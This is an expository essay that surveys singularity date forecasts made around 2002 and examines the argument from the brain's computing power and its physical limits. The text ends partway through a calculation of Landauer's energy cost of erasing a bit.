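# Singularity date predictions around 2002 and the argument from the brain's computing power

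## The singularity and the argument from computing power

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Around 2002, the people who expected one mostly dated it between 2010 and 2050, and most often between 2010 and 2030. Their main argument was that the brain performs a finite amount of computation and computers were getting exponentially more powerful, so a computer would do as much computation as a brain within a few decades. They expected machines as intelligent as people to come after that, and far more intelligent machines soon after those.

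### What "singularity" meant by 2002

The word "singularity" is older than the argument from computing power. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. By 2002 writers were using the word in at least three senses that were more precise but did not refer to the same event.

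The oldest definition of the singularity is a feedback loop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The definition includes no timetable and requires no particular hardware, though Good thought that designing the first such machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both.

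In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence central to the singularity. He saw four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thought accelerating progress alone would bring only a "glut of technical riches". He expected superhuman intelligence to make people's models of the future stop working, much as the known laws of physics stop working at the centre of a black hole.

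What this definition commits anyone to is less clear than it looks. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to pin it down in an email debate, preserved as *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Vinge reduced the claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for another few years, and the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up with some exasperation, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about when this would happen and how fast the changes would then come were separate from the concept. On that reading, which seems fair, a singularity date in Vinge's sense is a date for the first superhuman intelligence.

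The inventor Ray Kurzweil focused more on pace. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology appears to grow infinitely fast although its growth rate stays finite. This version is hard to date because an exponential curve has no vertical part, and the place where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. Anyone predicting a date has to choose a threshold, such as the year in which machines do more thinking than all of humanity, and nothing in the curve makes one threshold the right one.

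Other graphs added to the confusion. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, recounts that people began calculating a date for the singularity after Vinge introduced the term. The most famous calculation compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's power and gave 2035. Others chose the year when engineers would work with individual atoms, or the year when life expectancy would start rising by more than one year per year. World population fits a curve that goes to infinity in 2029, and some people took that for the singularity, although it has nothing to do with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky, who was then working on AI theory, wanted to keep the word for Vinge's meaning.

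### Counting computation

The forecasts depend on how many elementary calculations a machine does each second, called its operations per second, or ops. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 trillion, which Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, writes as 1.5 × 10¹². Here 10¹² is a one followed by twelve zeros. Each increase of one in the raised number is a factor of ten, or an "order of magnitude", so 10¹⁷ is a thousand times 10¹⁴.

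MIPS means millions of instructions per second, so one MIPS is 10⁶ ops. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the original Macintosh of 1984 at about half a MIPS. He writes that a program needs roughly 1 MIPS to track a white line through a camera and roughly 100 MIPS to follow a road. He puts the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, which Bostrom's paper reports as 10¹⁴ ops.

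FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.1 × 0.07. Kurzweil mentions IBM's Blue Gene, a supercomputer then under construction, with a projected speed of "one billion megaflops". That is 10⁹ × 10⁶, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

An instruction, a floating-point operation and the "calculation" that Kurzweil assigns to a connection between two neurons are different things, but forecasters often treated them as interchangeable. This confusion shifts the predicted dates by some years, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Kurzweil estimated that the calculations in a neural network are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and that a factor of 100 amounted to about six years of progress.

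The argument relied on Moore's law for the growth in computing power. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. At that pace, a chip with 10,000 components, typical of the mid-1970s, would be followed ten years later by one with 320,000. The forecasters usually used the term "Moore's law" more broadly. Bostrom admitted that "it is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says", and proposed using it to mean exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil also preferred to track speed per unit of cost, because clever design makes computers faster in ways that a transistor count doesn't measure.

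Small differences in how long computing power takes to double have a large effect over a decade. If it doubles every 12 months, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. With a doubling time of 18 months it grows about a hundredfold, and with 24 months only 32-fold. People cited all three doubling times at the end of the 1990s. Bostrom and Moravec both thought the doubling time had recently shrunk to about a year.

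To explain why such growth surprises people, Kurzweil retold the story of the emperor who promises one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. The total is about four billion grains halfway across the board, the yield of one large field, and 18 million trillion at the end. By Kurzweil's count, computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them just into the second half of the board.

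### The argument in five steps

The hardware half of the argument, as Bostrom states it, is to estimate the brain's computational capacity, extrapolate processor speed using Moore's law, and work out when computers will have enough raw power to match a human intellect. The full argument, from the brain to the singularity, has five steps.

1. The brain's computation is finite. Whatever the brain does to produce intelligence, some finite number of operations per second can match it. This is the finiteness premise.
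2. Researchers can estimate that number, at least roughly.
3. Computers will reach the number by a certain year, which follows from the growth trend. The moment when they reach it is hardware parity.
4. Software will follow. Given fast enough machines, people will find the programs that turn them into human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do.
5. Human-level AI will soon lead to a singularity, because such machines will improve themselves or build better successors. The result is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

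The finiteness premise is mostly conceptual. It depends on what counts as matching a brain and on whether computation can reproduce thinking at all. It is also partly empirical, since the physics of the brain might matter. In his paper, Bostrom says it is implausible that neurons exploit quantum effects, and simply assumes that they don't.

The premise alone doesn't give a date. The year comes from steps 2 and 3, which are empirical. Anatomists can count neurons and connections, and industry analysts can plot the price of computing. But step 2 also depends on a conceptual choice about how much of the brain's detail a machine has to copy. Vinge describes a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where this choice led to very different estimates. The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware. One minority thought the largest computers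 of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another suspected that the shortfall might be as large as ten orders, a difference of a factor of ten million.

Step 4 is also an empirical forecast, but it never had a trend behind it as good as the one for hardware. Kurzweil called powerful enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Vinge expected the programming to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Moravec came closest to offering a trend, arguing that AI programs tend to improve at the rate at which researchers get faster computers.

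Step 5 rests on a conceptual point, Good's observation that an intelligent machine could design machines. The claim that more intelligent machines would follow "soon" is empirical. Vinge had "little doubt" that they could follow human-level ones "shortly thereafter", and Kurzweil wrote that a computer at the human level "will necessarily soar past it". Neither supported his remark with a measurement, whereas step 3 is supported by a century of price data. This difference is easy to miss when the argument ends in a single calendar year, because the year seems as reliable as the arithmetic that produced it.

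### Four events behind one date

A "singularity date" from this period can refer to any of four events. The earliest is hardware parity in a supercomputer, when one machine does as many operations per second as a brain. Moravec thought the largest machines of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less.

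Moravec dated a later event, hardware parity in a machine costing about $1,000. Even if everyone agrees on the brain's computing power, parity in a $20 million machine comes long before parity in a $1,000 one. The first price is 20,000 times the second, a difference of a little over fourteen doublings in computing power per dollar. That takes about 14 years if it doubles every 12 months and about 21 years if it doubles every 18. Kurzweil's essay has a similar gap, with supercomputers reaching parity by 2010 and $1,000 of computing reaching it in the early 2020s. Bostrom was concerned with a point in between, when AI researchers would get regular access to a sufficiently powerful machine, and he allowed up to ten years for this after the best supercomputers reached parity.

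Human-level AI is a separate event because it also needs the software. The singularity comes last, and how long it comes after human-level AI depends partly on the definition. Vinge defines it as the arrival of the first superhuman intelligence, which requires only a short step beyond human-level AI. Kurzweil's definition requires technical change as a whole to become extremely fast, which could take decades more. Two people might therefore agree on all the facts about computing and neuroscience and still give dates thirty years apart.

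### Where the dates circulated

Much of this discussion took place among a small number of people who read each other's work. Many belonged to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to extend human abilities. In the 1990s they met on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in California in 1992. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as members. Bostrom (1998) told the list about Moravec's paper in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper* when it came out in March 1998. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) started a smaller, members-only list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible, and described the Extropians list as its parent. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the SL4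 list (for "Shock Level Four"), on superintelligent AI and related subjects, carried its first email on 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, was founded on 27 July. The groups overlapped heavily, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for lending SL4 its chat server. Kurzweil aimed at a wider public. His company's press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), announced a website that had the singularity as a major focus and a lifelike, talking virtual hostess who answered visitors' questions.

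Dates could change meaning as they passed through these channels. In June 2002 the Extropians list discussed a magazine item under the subject line "Singularity by 2010?". The item quoted Ian Pearson, apparently British Telecom's resident futurist, as saying he had a prototype design for something that might be 50 billion times smarter than the human brain, with a target date of 2010. Finney (2002), in *Re: New Scientist Note: Singularity by 2010?*, suspected a transcription error and pointed to another text, which predicted that computers would catch up with overall human intelligence by 2015 and then design their own successors. The exchange thus placed a target date for a single machine and a forecast of human-level AI under the same heading of "singularity".

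## The dates people gave around 2002

The range of 2010 to 2050 summarizes scattered statements by people who were often dating different events. The closest thing to an explicit range comes from John Smart, a teacher who ran a website called Singularity Watch. In text from the site that a reader copied to the Extropians list in September 2000, Smart (2000) placed the singularity 10 to 140 years away, depending on which computer scientist, futurist or systems theorist one agreed with. That gives 2010 to 2140, which starts in the same year as the usual range but ends ninety years later. Smart added that many estimates put the transition as early as 2020 to 2030.

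### The published forecasts

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but gave no best guess within that range. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reported only the late end, writing in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) that Vinge expected the event "by perhaps 2025 or 2030". Broderick also describes a talk in February 1995 at which Vinge told computing professionals that some fans had formed a "2014 Club", and then, smiling, gave the exact day as 13 May 2014. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the singularity comes only after 2210, but he used a plague war to delay progress because the plot needed civilization to last longer.

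Moravec mainly predicted dates for hardware. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue by a research group that studies AI forecasts, he projected in 1978 that cheap hardware equal to a human brain was ten years away, and that machines that think as well as people would begin to appear then if software kept pace. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In his 1998 paper, he expected the cheap machine in the 2020s.

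Several older forecasts in the same catalogue fall outside the usual range or span it. Good wrote in 1970 that human-level AI would come in 1993, give or take a decade, so his range ended in 2003. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, estimated in 1985 that a general theory of intelligence would take between one and fifty years. He added another ten or fifteen years for a machine close to human ability in some technical professions, which gives a date between 1996 and 2050. David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years.

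Kurzweil gave a different date for nearly every stage. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, a talk on the science website Edge, expected that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy as much computing power as the brain has. He thought machine intelligence comparable to a person's would exist within thirty years, possibly much sooner, and that machines would overtake the combined thinking of all humanity around 2030. He put the singularity itself "somewhere right before the middle of the 21st century". He also recalled that in the 1980s he had expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and said he had basically not changed his mind. Kurzweil's date can therefore differ by nearly thirty years depending on which stage is meant. The year now usually attributed to him, 2045, comes from his 2005 book.

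Bostrom's 1997 paper forecast when hardware would match the brain, but it did not predict superintelligence by 2033. He expected the best supercomputers to match a brain between 2004 and 2008 if 10¹⁴ ops are enough, and between 2015 and 2024 if it takes 10¹⁷. He was much less sure of the software, and called his estimate that neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough by 2012 "a wild guess". For superintelligence, he offered to outline "the case for believing" that it would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He wrote this a decade after the paper, so his odds in 1997 may have been different, though the postscript fits the original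 wording.

Pearson, the British Telecom futurist, had a longer timetable. Finney copied it from another of Pearson's texts into the June 2002 exchange about his "2010" remark. Pearson predicted that computers would catch up with people in 2015. By 2020, machine knowledge would greatly exceed human knowledge, and even the smartest people would be unable to understand some of it. By 2048, computers would be approaching the limits of physics, and a single device would have at least a billion times the capability of a human brain.

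Finney then checked Pearson's record, which was rare in these discussions. Pearson had predicted AI doctors by 2001 and, by 2003, robot talk-show hosts and a Barbie doll that demands money for clothes. Finney reckoned that about a third of the predictions for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. He also looked at the first ten medical predictions in a 1997 version of the timeline, all due by 2001, and thought none had come true on a wide scale. A third may not be a terrible score for predictions this odd, but they were for the current year and the next, whereas Pearson's date for human-level AI was thirteen years away.

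### Yudkowsky's dates and Clemmensen's 2006

Yudkowsky gave at least five dates in six years, and some of them were not forecasts. He gave the first, 2021, in his 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, calculating it from hardware growth and a simple model of machines improving their own hardware. In September 1999, he told the Extropians list that AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

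The years 2005 and 2010 appear again in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which gives 2010 as the target for finishing a self-improving AI, with 2005 as the preferred date. Yudkowsky wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He set a deadline because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines atom by atom, would lead to weapons capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted the AI to exist first. Since 2005 was the date he wanted rather than the one he expected, it shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction.

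Yudkowsky also made real forecasts. In January 2002 a reader who had searched the archives reminded him that a year earlier he had put the singularity between 2008 and 2025. He replied, without giving a calculation, that his range was now 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

The same reader had thought that Yudkowsky was predicting 2006. That date came from Dan Clemmensen, another list member, who in 1996 had forecast a singularity within ten years. He expected it to begin on the internet, perhaps with one programmer whose software helped to write better software. In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) conceded that the date was arbitrary but still thought it was right, or at least "not completely ridiculous".

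He also claimed that everyone who had changed their prediction had moved it earlier, so opinion was converging on his date. This fits Yudkowsky, whose range had moved three to five years earlier in a single year, but not Moravec, whose date for cheap brain-scale hardware had moved from about 1988 to 2030 and then slightly back into the 2020s. *Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010), written by an enthusiast, reported the opposite pattern, that people were becoming more conservative and pushing their dates further into the future. Each observation could be right for its own decade.

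### What ordinary enthusiasts believed

Gordon Worley's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) is probably the best single record of what the rank and file thought. He wrote it for people already familiar with transhumanism, on behalf of the "Singularitarians" who hoped to hasten the singularity. The FAQ is undated, as is his announcement of it on NanoDot, a nanotechnology news site. It must be later than the start of February 2000, because Worley recommends the SL4 mailing list, which began that month. He also refers readers to *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 1999), and an archive keeps the FAQ alongside a copy of that document revised in April 2001. About 2001 is therefore a reasonable date, though it could be a year earlier or later.

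Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that the question Singularitarians heard most was "When will the Singularity happen?" Their answers ranged from "now" to around 2030. Those who said "now" thought adequate hardware already existed and only the software was missing. Worley considered an immediate "hard take-off", a sudden jump from a self-improving AI to a singularity, impossible with the nanotechnology of the day. The earliest predictions for a hard take-off fell between 2005 and 2010, and the more cautious ones reached 2030.

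According to Worley, most Singularitarians also agreed that if the singularity had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it for good or for a very long time. This is a much stronger belief than expecting the singularity by 2030, because it implies that a delay would more likely be due to a disaster than to AI being harder than people thought.

Worley allowed for that possibility elsewhere. He thought that by 2040 at the latest, it should be possible to "brute force" the singularity by having computers try out all possible code, perhaps with a genetic algorithm, until they hit on a suitable AI. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that work best. Worley called this a last resort, in case people turned out not to be smart enough to write the AI themselves. But when asked how much computing power the singularity needs, he answered that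 nobody was completely sure, and that in his opinion the key was software.

Another FAQ, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues), from the Extropy Institute's old website, puts the "most common guess" for the near edge of the singularity later, at about 2035. Dani Eder, Peter McCluskey and Robert Munafo initialled the answer. They compared the brain with the computers of 1998 and concluded that total brainpower, human and machine together, would begin to jump in about 32 years, which would be 2030 rather than 2035. The extra five years may be left over from an older version, since AI Impacts lists a 1993 argument by Eder that also arrived at 2035.

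The same FAQ distinguishes between two definitions of the singularity. Eder and McCluskey define it as the time when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. Such a peak has a date, even if nobody knows it. Vinge defines it as a limit on foresight, which Eder and McCluskey call a horizon and would expect to move away as time passes. A singularity in Vinge's sense would therefore have no fixed date, such as 2035.

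In a similar discussion on a Wikipedia talk page in February 2001, the encyclopedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested 2021 for cheap brain-scale computing, then added 30 years as a safety margin, which gives 2051. Other enthusiasts gave dates without any calculation. The 2010 page on futurist thought records its creator's "gut-feeling estimate" from around 1998 that the necessary technology would exist between late 2010 and late 2014.

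In January 2003, Eder returned to the subject in a discussion on the SL4 list about dating "TEOTWAWKI", the end of the world as we know it. He predicted that the singularity would come seven years after computing became cheaper than the brainpower of a design engineer, which gave a range of 2015 to 2030 (Eder, 2003, *Dating TEOTWAWKI*). Another member, Michael LaTorra, liked the approach but thought the numbers too uncertain to fix even a range. He singled out the seven years, which Eder had allowed for people to put the machines to good use, and suggested that this might take much less time with the next generation of computers than it had with the personal computer.

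### Dates that had nothing to do with brains

Some people got a date without estimating the brain's power. A second part of Eder's 1993 argument used world population growth and also pointed to 2035. The Extropian FAQ contains a more general version, in which historical events are scored by importance and those above some cut-off get closer together towards the present. The contributors thought the best-fitting curve has the form 1/(T − x), where x is the year. This curve goes to infinity when x reaches T, so fitting it to the past produces a date. They added that the pattern might be a selection effect. That seems a serious worry, since people remember recent events better than old ones and may score them as more important.

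Others bet on a stand-in for the singularity. In 1996 Finney set up a claim on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market, about when someone would win the Feynman Grand Prize. The prize required a robot arm that fit inside a cube 100 nanometres across and a calculating device that fit inside a cube 50 nanometres across. Finney (2002) suspected that building them would take nearly singularity-level technology. For the first couple of years traders put the date between the late 2020s and 2030. From 1999 their estimate settled around 2020 or slightly earlier, and in March 2002 it was 2018.

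A separate market, which the nanotechnology organisation Foresight Institute ran from 1999 to 2001, gave similar results. *Singularity When?* (Hibbert 2002) reported the prices traders bid and asked on whether someone would win the prize by a given year: 25 and 30 for 2010, 40 and 50 for 2015, and 65 and 75 for 2020. Read as percentages, these prices imply that traders thought the prize had about an even chance of being won by some point between 2015 and 2020. These are the only figures from the period that attach odds to a series of years. But the odds are on nanotechnology, so they say little about a singularity to anyone who thinks that AI could arrive without tiny robot arms, or the arms without AI.

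### People who wouldn't give a date

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, agreed with Kurzweil that human-level AI would come and would revolutionize society, but he objected to putting a date on it. In a March 2002 reply to Kurzweil on Edge, he wrote that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002, *Ray Kurzweil*). It might take five years or 500, though he doubted that it would take as long as 500. If the missing piece is ideas, no one can predict from the growth of hardware when they will come, so McCarthy was rejecting Kurzweil's method and not just giving a more cautious estimate.

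McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. He thought technology had changed human life faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. At the start of the nineteenth, crossing the United States to the Pacific took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railroad. The telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light in the home all came before 1900. He asked which century's inventions people would find harder to give up for a month, and thought the answer was obviously the nineteenth's. His examples are a fair challenge to Kurzweil's claim that progress in general was speeding up. One could reply, though, that the test measures how much people depend on an invention, and that Kurzweil's argument needs only the price of computing to keep falling.

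Broderick quotes an argument Clemmensen made against his own forecast. If technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will happen in the last year before it. Ten years before, there will be little sign of it, so nobody has good reason to agree with a prediction made that early, even if it turns out to be right. Broderick found this persuasive "even if the dating was preposterous". He was wary of trends in general because they become less reliable the further they are extended. He gave the supposed curve of scientific progress towards a singularity a 5 on a "bogosity" scale, where quantum theory scored zero and creationism scored 10.

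In a March 2002 message that Finney quotes, Harvey, a sceptic on the Extropians list, offered to bet anyone $10,000 that there would be no singularity by 1 January 2010. He joked that this could be his retirement plan, but required that the two sides first agree on what the singularity is.

### Counting the dates

The table has one row for each event that a person dated between 1988 and January 2003. It leaves out the market prices and Waltz's forecast. The rows for Smart, Worley and Broderick show what other people thought.

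| Person | Year of statement | Date given | Event | Basis stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | before 2010 | hardware parity, supercomputer | brain estimate and hardware growth |
| Moravec | 1988 | by 2030 | hardware parity, $1,000 machine | brain estimate and hardware growth |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | singularity | mainly hardware growth |
| Eder | 1993 | 2035 | singularity | hardware growth; population growth |
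| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | singularity | hardware growth, then self-improving hardware |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | before May 2006 | singularity | accelerating technology, the internet |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 2004–2024 | hardware parity, supercomputer | two brain estimates and Moore's law |
| Bostrom | 1997 | by 2033 (a "case") | superintelligence | hardware growth and neuroscience |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | hardware parity, cheap machine | brain estimate and hardware growth |
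| Hibbert and colleagues | 1998 figures | about 2035 | singularity | brain estimate and hardware growth |
| *Futurist Thought and Singularity* | about 1998 | late 2010 to late 2014 | technology needed for a singularity | gut feeling |
| Yudkowsky | about 2000 | 2010 (a target) | singularity | getting ahead of nanotechnology |
| Smart | 2000 | 2010–2140, many at 2020–2030 | singularity | other people's estimates |
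| Wales | 2001 | 2021, or 2051 with a margin | hardware parity, cheap machine | hardware growth |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | about 2021 | hardware parity, $1,000 machine | brain estimate and hardware growth |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2020–2050 | human-level AI | hardware growth and brain research |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | just before 2050 | singularity | accelerating technology |
| Worley | about 2001 | "now" to about 2030 | singularity | Singularitarians' opinions |
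| Broderick | 2001 | 2025 or 2030 | singularity | Vinge's opinion |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | 2005–2020 | singularity | none |
| McCarthy | 2002 | perhaps 5 years, perhaps 500 | human-level AI | missing concepts |
| Pearson | 2002 | 2015 | human-level AI | none |
| Eder | 2003 | 2015–2030 | singularity | cost of computing against an engineer's |

Ten of the 23 rows fall entirely within 2010 to 2030, if we ignore the margin on Wales's figure. Seven more are ranges that overlap those years, five lie outside them, and the remaining row is McCarthy's. So "most often between 2010 and 2030" is a fair description if we count the overlapping ranges.

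The ten dates are of different kinds, though. Four are only for when hardware would match the brain's computing power, one is Yudkowsky's target, and one is Broderick repeating Vinge. The other four are for human-level AI or a singularity: Pearson's 2015, Eder's range, one person's gut feeling, and Yudkowsky's 2021, which by 2002 he had already replaced. Much of the apparent agreement on 2010 to 2030 comes from counting hardware forecasts together with forecasts of human-level AI or a singularity.

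The entries aren't independent. Eder has two rows and helped write a third, and the people in the table read and quoted each other. More importantly, they selected themselves. Someone who expected a singularity in 2300, or never, had little reason to join a mailing list about it and post a date. The list is good evidence of which dates circulated among enthusiasts, but very poor evidence of what computer scientists or the public expected.

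Broderick describes a US Air Force study, released in June 1996, of what the world might be like in 2025. The study had more than 200 participants and ran to 3,300 pages, but none of its six scenarios featured a singularity. The scenarios included a world controlled by multinational corporations, one dominated by China, and one of high technology and widespread anxiety.

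## Does the brain perform a finite amount of computation?

The brain almost certainly performs a finite amount of computation, but that is a weaker result than it sounds. A number with fifty zeros is finite, and nobody has any idea how to build a computer that does that many operations per second. The forecasts need three claims to be true:

- The brain is a finite physical system, with limited matter and energy in a limited space.
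- A computer can reproduce the brain's relevant behaviour.
- Reproducing it takes few enough operations that people can build a machine to do it.

Simulating a finite brain could still take an impractical amount of computation. The most literal way to do it is atom by atom. A 1.5-kilogram brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and chemists typically simulate molecules in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so one second of brain activity would take around 10⁴¹ updates. Bostrom's higher estimate, which allows for simulating every neuron separately, is 10¹⁷ ops, a trillion trillion times smaller. The forecasts depend on how much of the physics a simulation can leave out, and knowing that the brain is finite doesn't settle that.

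It is easier to argue that a finite brain is computable, although the argument is almost a trick. If a person can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, a table could list a response to every possible history of inputs, and looking up an entry in a table is a computation. But the table would be too large for anyone to write down. About a million cells send signals down the optic nerve, according to Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computing power would match the brain, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. If each cell either fires or stays silent in a given hundredth of a second, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs in that time alone, a number with about 300,000 digits.

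*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, relies on a more general principle, the physical Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and time, can compute any function that a physical process can compute. If the brain's activity is such a function, a Turing machine can compute it too. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this wouldn't show that the computation is feasible.

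### How much information fits in a brain

Physics limits how much information any object can hold. The best-known limit comes from Jacob Bekenstein, a physicist who studied black holes. It limits an object's entropy, which measures how many distinguishable states the object could be in and therefore how much information it can store.

*Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics* (Bekenstein, 2001) derives a version of the limit from a thought experiment. Someone drops an object into a much heavier black hole, from so far away that the hole radiates away exactly the object's energy while the object falls. After absorbing the object, the hole has the same mass as at the start. It also has the same entropy, because the entropy of a simple black hole depends only on its mass. The object's entropy has disappeared, but total entropy cannot fall, so the radiation must have carried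 away at least as much entropy as the object held. The amount the radiation carried away depends only on the object's size and energy.

In the standard units that *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) uses, the bound is

S ≤ 2πkRE / ħc

where S is the entropy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, and E is its total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass. The other symbols are constants of nature: k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k × ln 2 converts the result to bits. A brain of 1.5 kilograms and 1.5 litres would fit, if it were round, in a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, and its mass is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ joules. The bound is then about 3 × 10⁴² bits. Bekenstein puts all the books in the Library of Congress at 10¹⁵ bits.

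The number is so large because it covers every level of the object's structure. Bekenstein gives the example of the iron in a magnetic tape. A chemist counts the states of its atoms, while an engineer who wants to store data counts only the states of magnetic regions that each contain many atoms, and gets a much smaller entropy. Bekenstein's bound also includes the states of quarks and electrons. There is no evidence that the brain stores memories in the arrangement of its quarks, so the bound is far too high to be an estimate of what the brain stores.

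Physicists have argued about exactly what the bound covers. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), the widely accepted proven version comes from Horacio Casini, who restated the bound in terms of how well an observer can distinguish the contents of a region from empty space. That version doesn't fully match Bekenstein's original idea of a limit set by size and energy. These disputes hardly matter for the brain, since the forecasts would still hold if the true limit were a million times higher or lower.

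Also, the finiteness premise is about operations per second, and a limit on storage does not limit speed. According to Carlsmith, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop could do at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, with a memory that "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". Like the storage limit, this speed limit is finite but does not help in choosing a year. Bostrom mentions the Bekenstein bound in his 1997 paper, but only as a reason why computing power cannot grow exponentially forever.

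### Why noise helps

A different worry is that the brain is an analog device. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, so describing it exactly takes infinitely many digits. If all those digits affected what people think, no digital computer could perform the same computation.

Noise makes nearly all of the digits irrelevant. The voltage across a neuron's membrane is about −70 millivolts at rest and rises to about +30 when the neuron fires. If random fluctuations blur it by one millivolt, it has only about a hundred distinguishable levels, and recording which one it is at takes fewer than seven bits. Bostrom allowed five bits for each signal between neurons. He also pointed out that large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so the brain uses much of its capacity for repetition.

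In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two nearly identical copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so differences smaller than the brain's noise could still affect its later behaviour. A computer therefore couldn't predict what a particular brain will do next week. But a real brain with slightly different noise would also have behaved differently, and it would still have been intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

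Of the physical arguments, the one from noise does the most to make the required computation look feasible. But noise limits only how precisely a simulation has to track each quantity, not how many quantities it has to track. If thousands of chemical concentrations inside each neuron affect thought, a simulation has to track all of them, even if only roughly. Noise is also more severe in some parts of the brain than in others. Bostrom thought time steps of about a millisecond would be fine enough for almost everything, except possibly locating sounds. Carlsmith notes that neurons in an owl's hearing system can detect timing to within ten microseconds, which is a hundred times finer.

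### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's principle gives a much lower ceiling than Lloyd's. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to release heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible starting states become one, so the entropy of the bit falls, and the computer has to release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. The minimum energy released per erased bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero).

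The brain runs at about 310 kelvins, and it sheds heat through warm blood and a warm skull, so this is the right temperature even on a cold day. The minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

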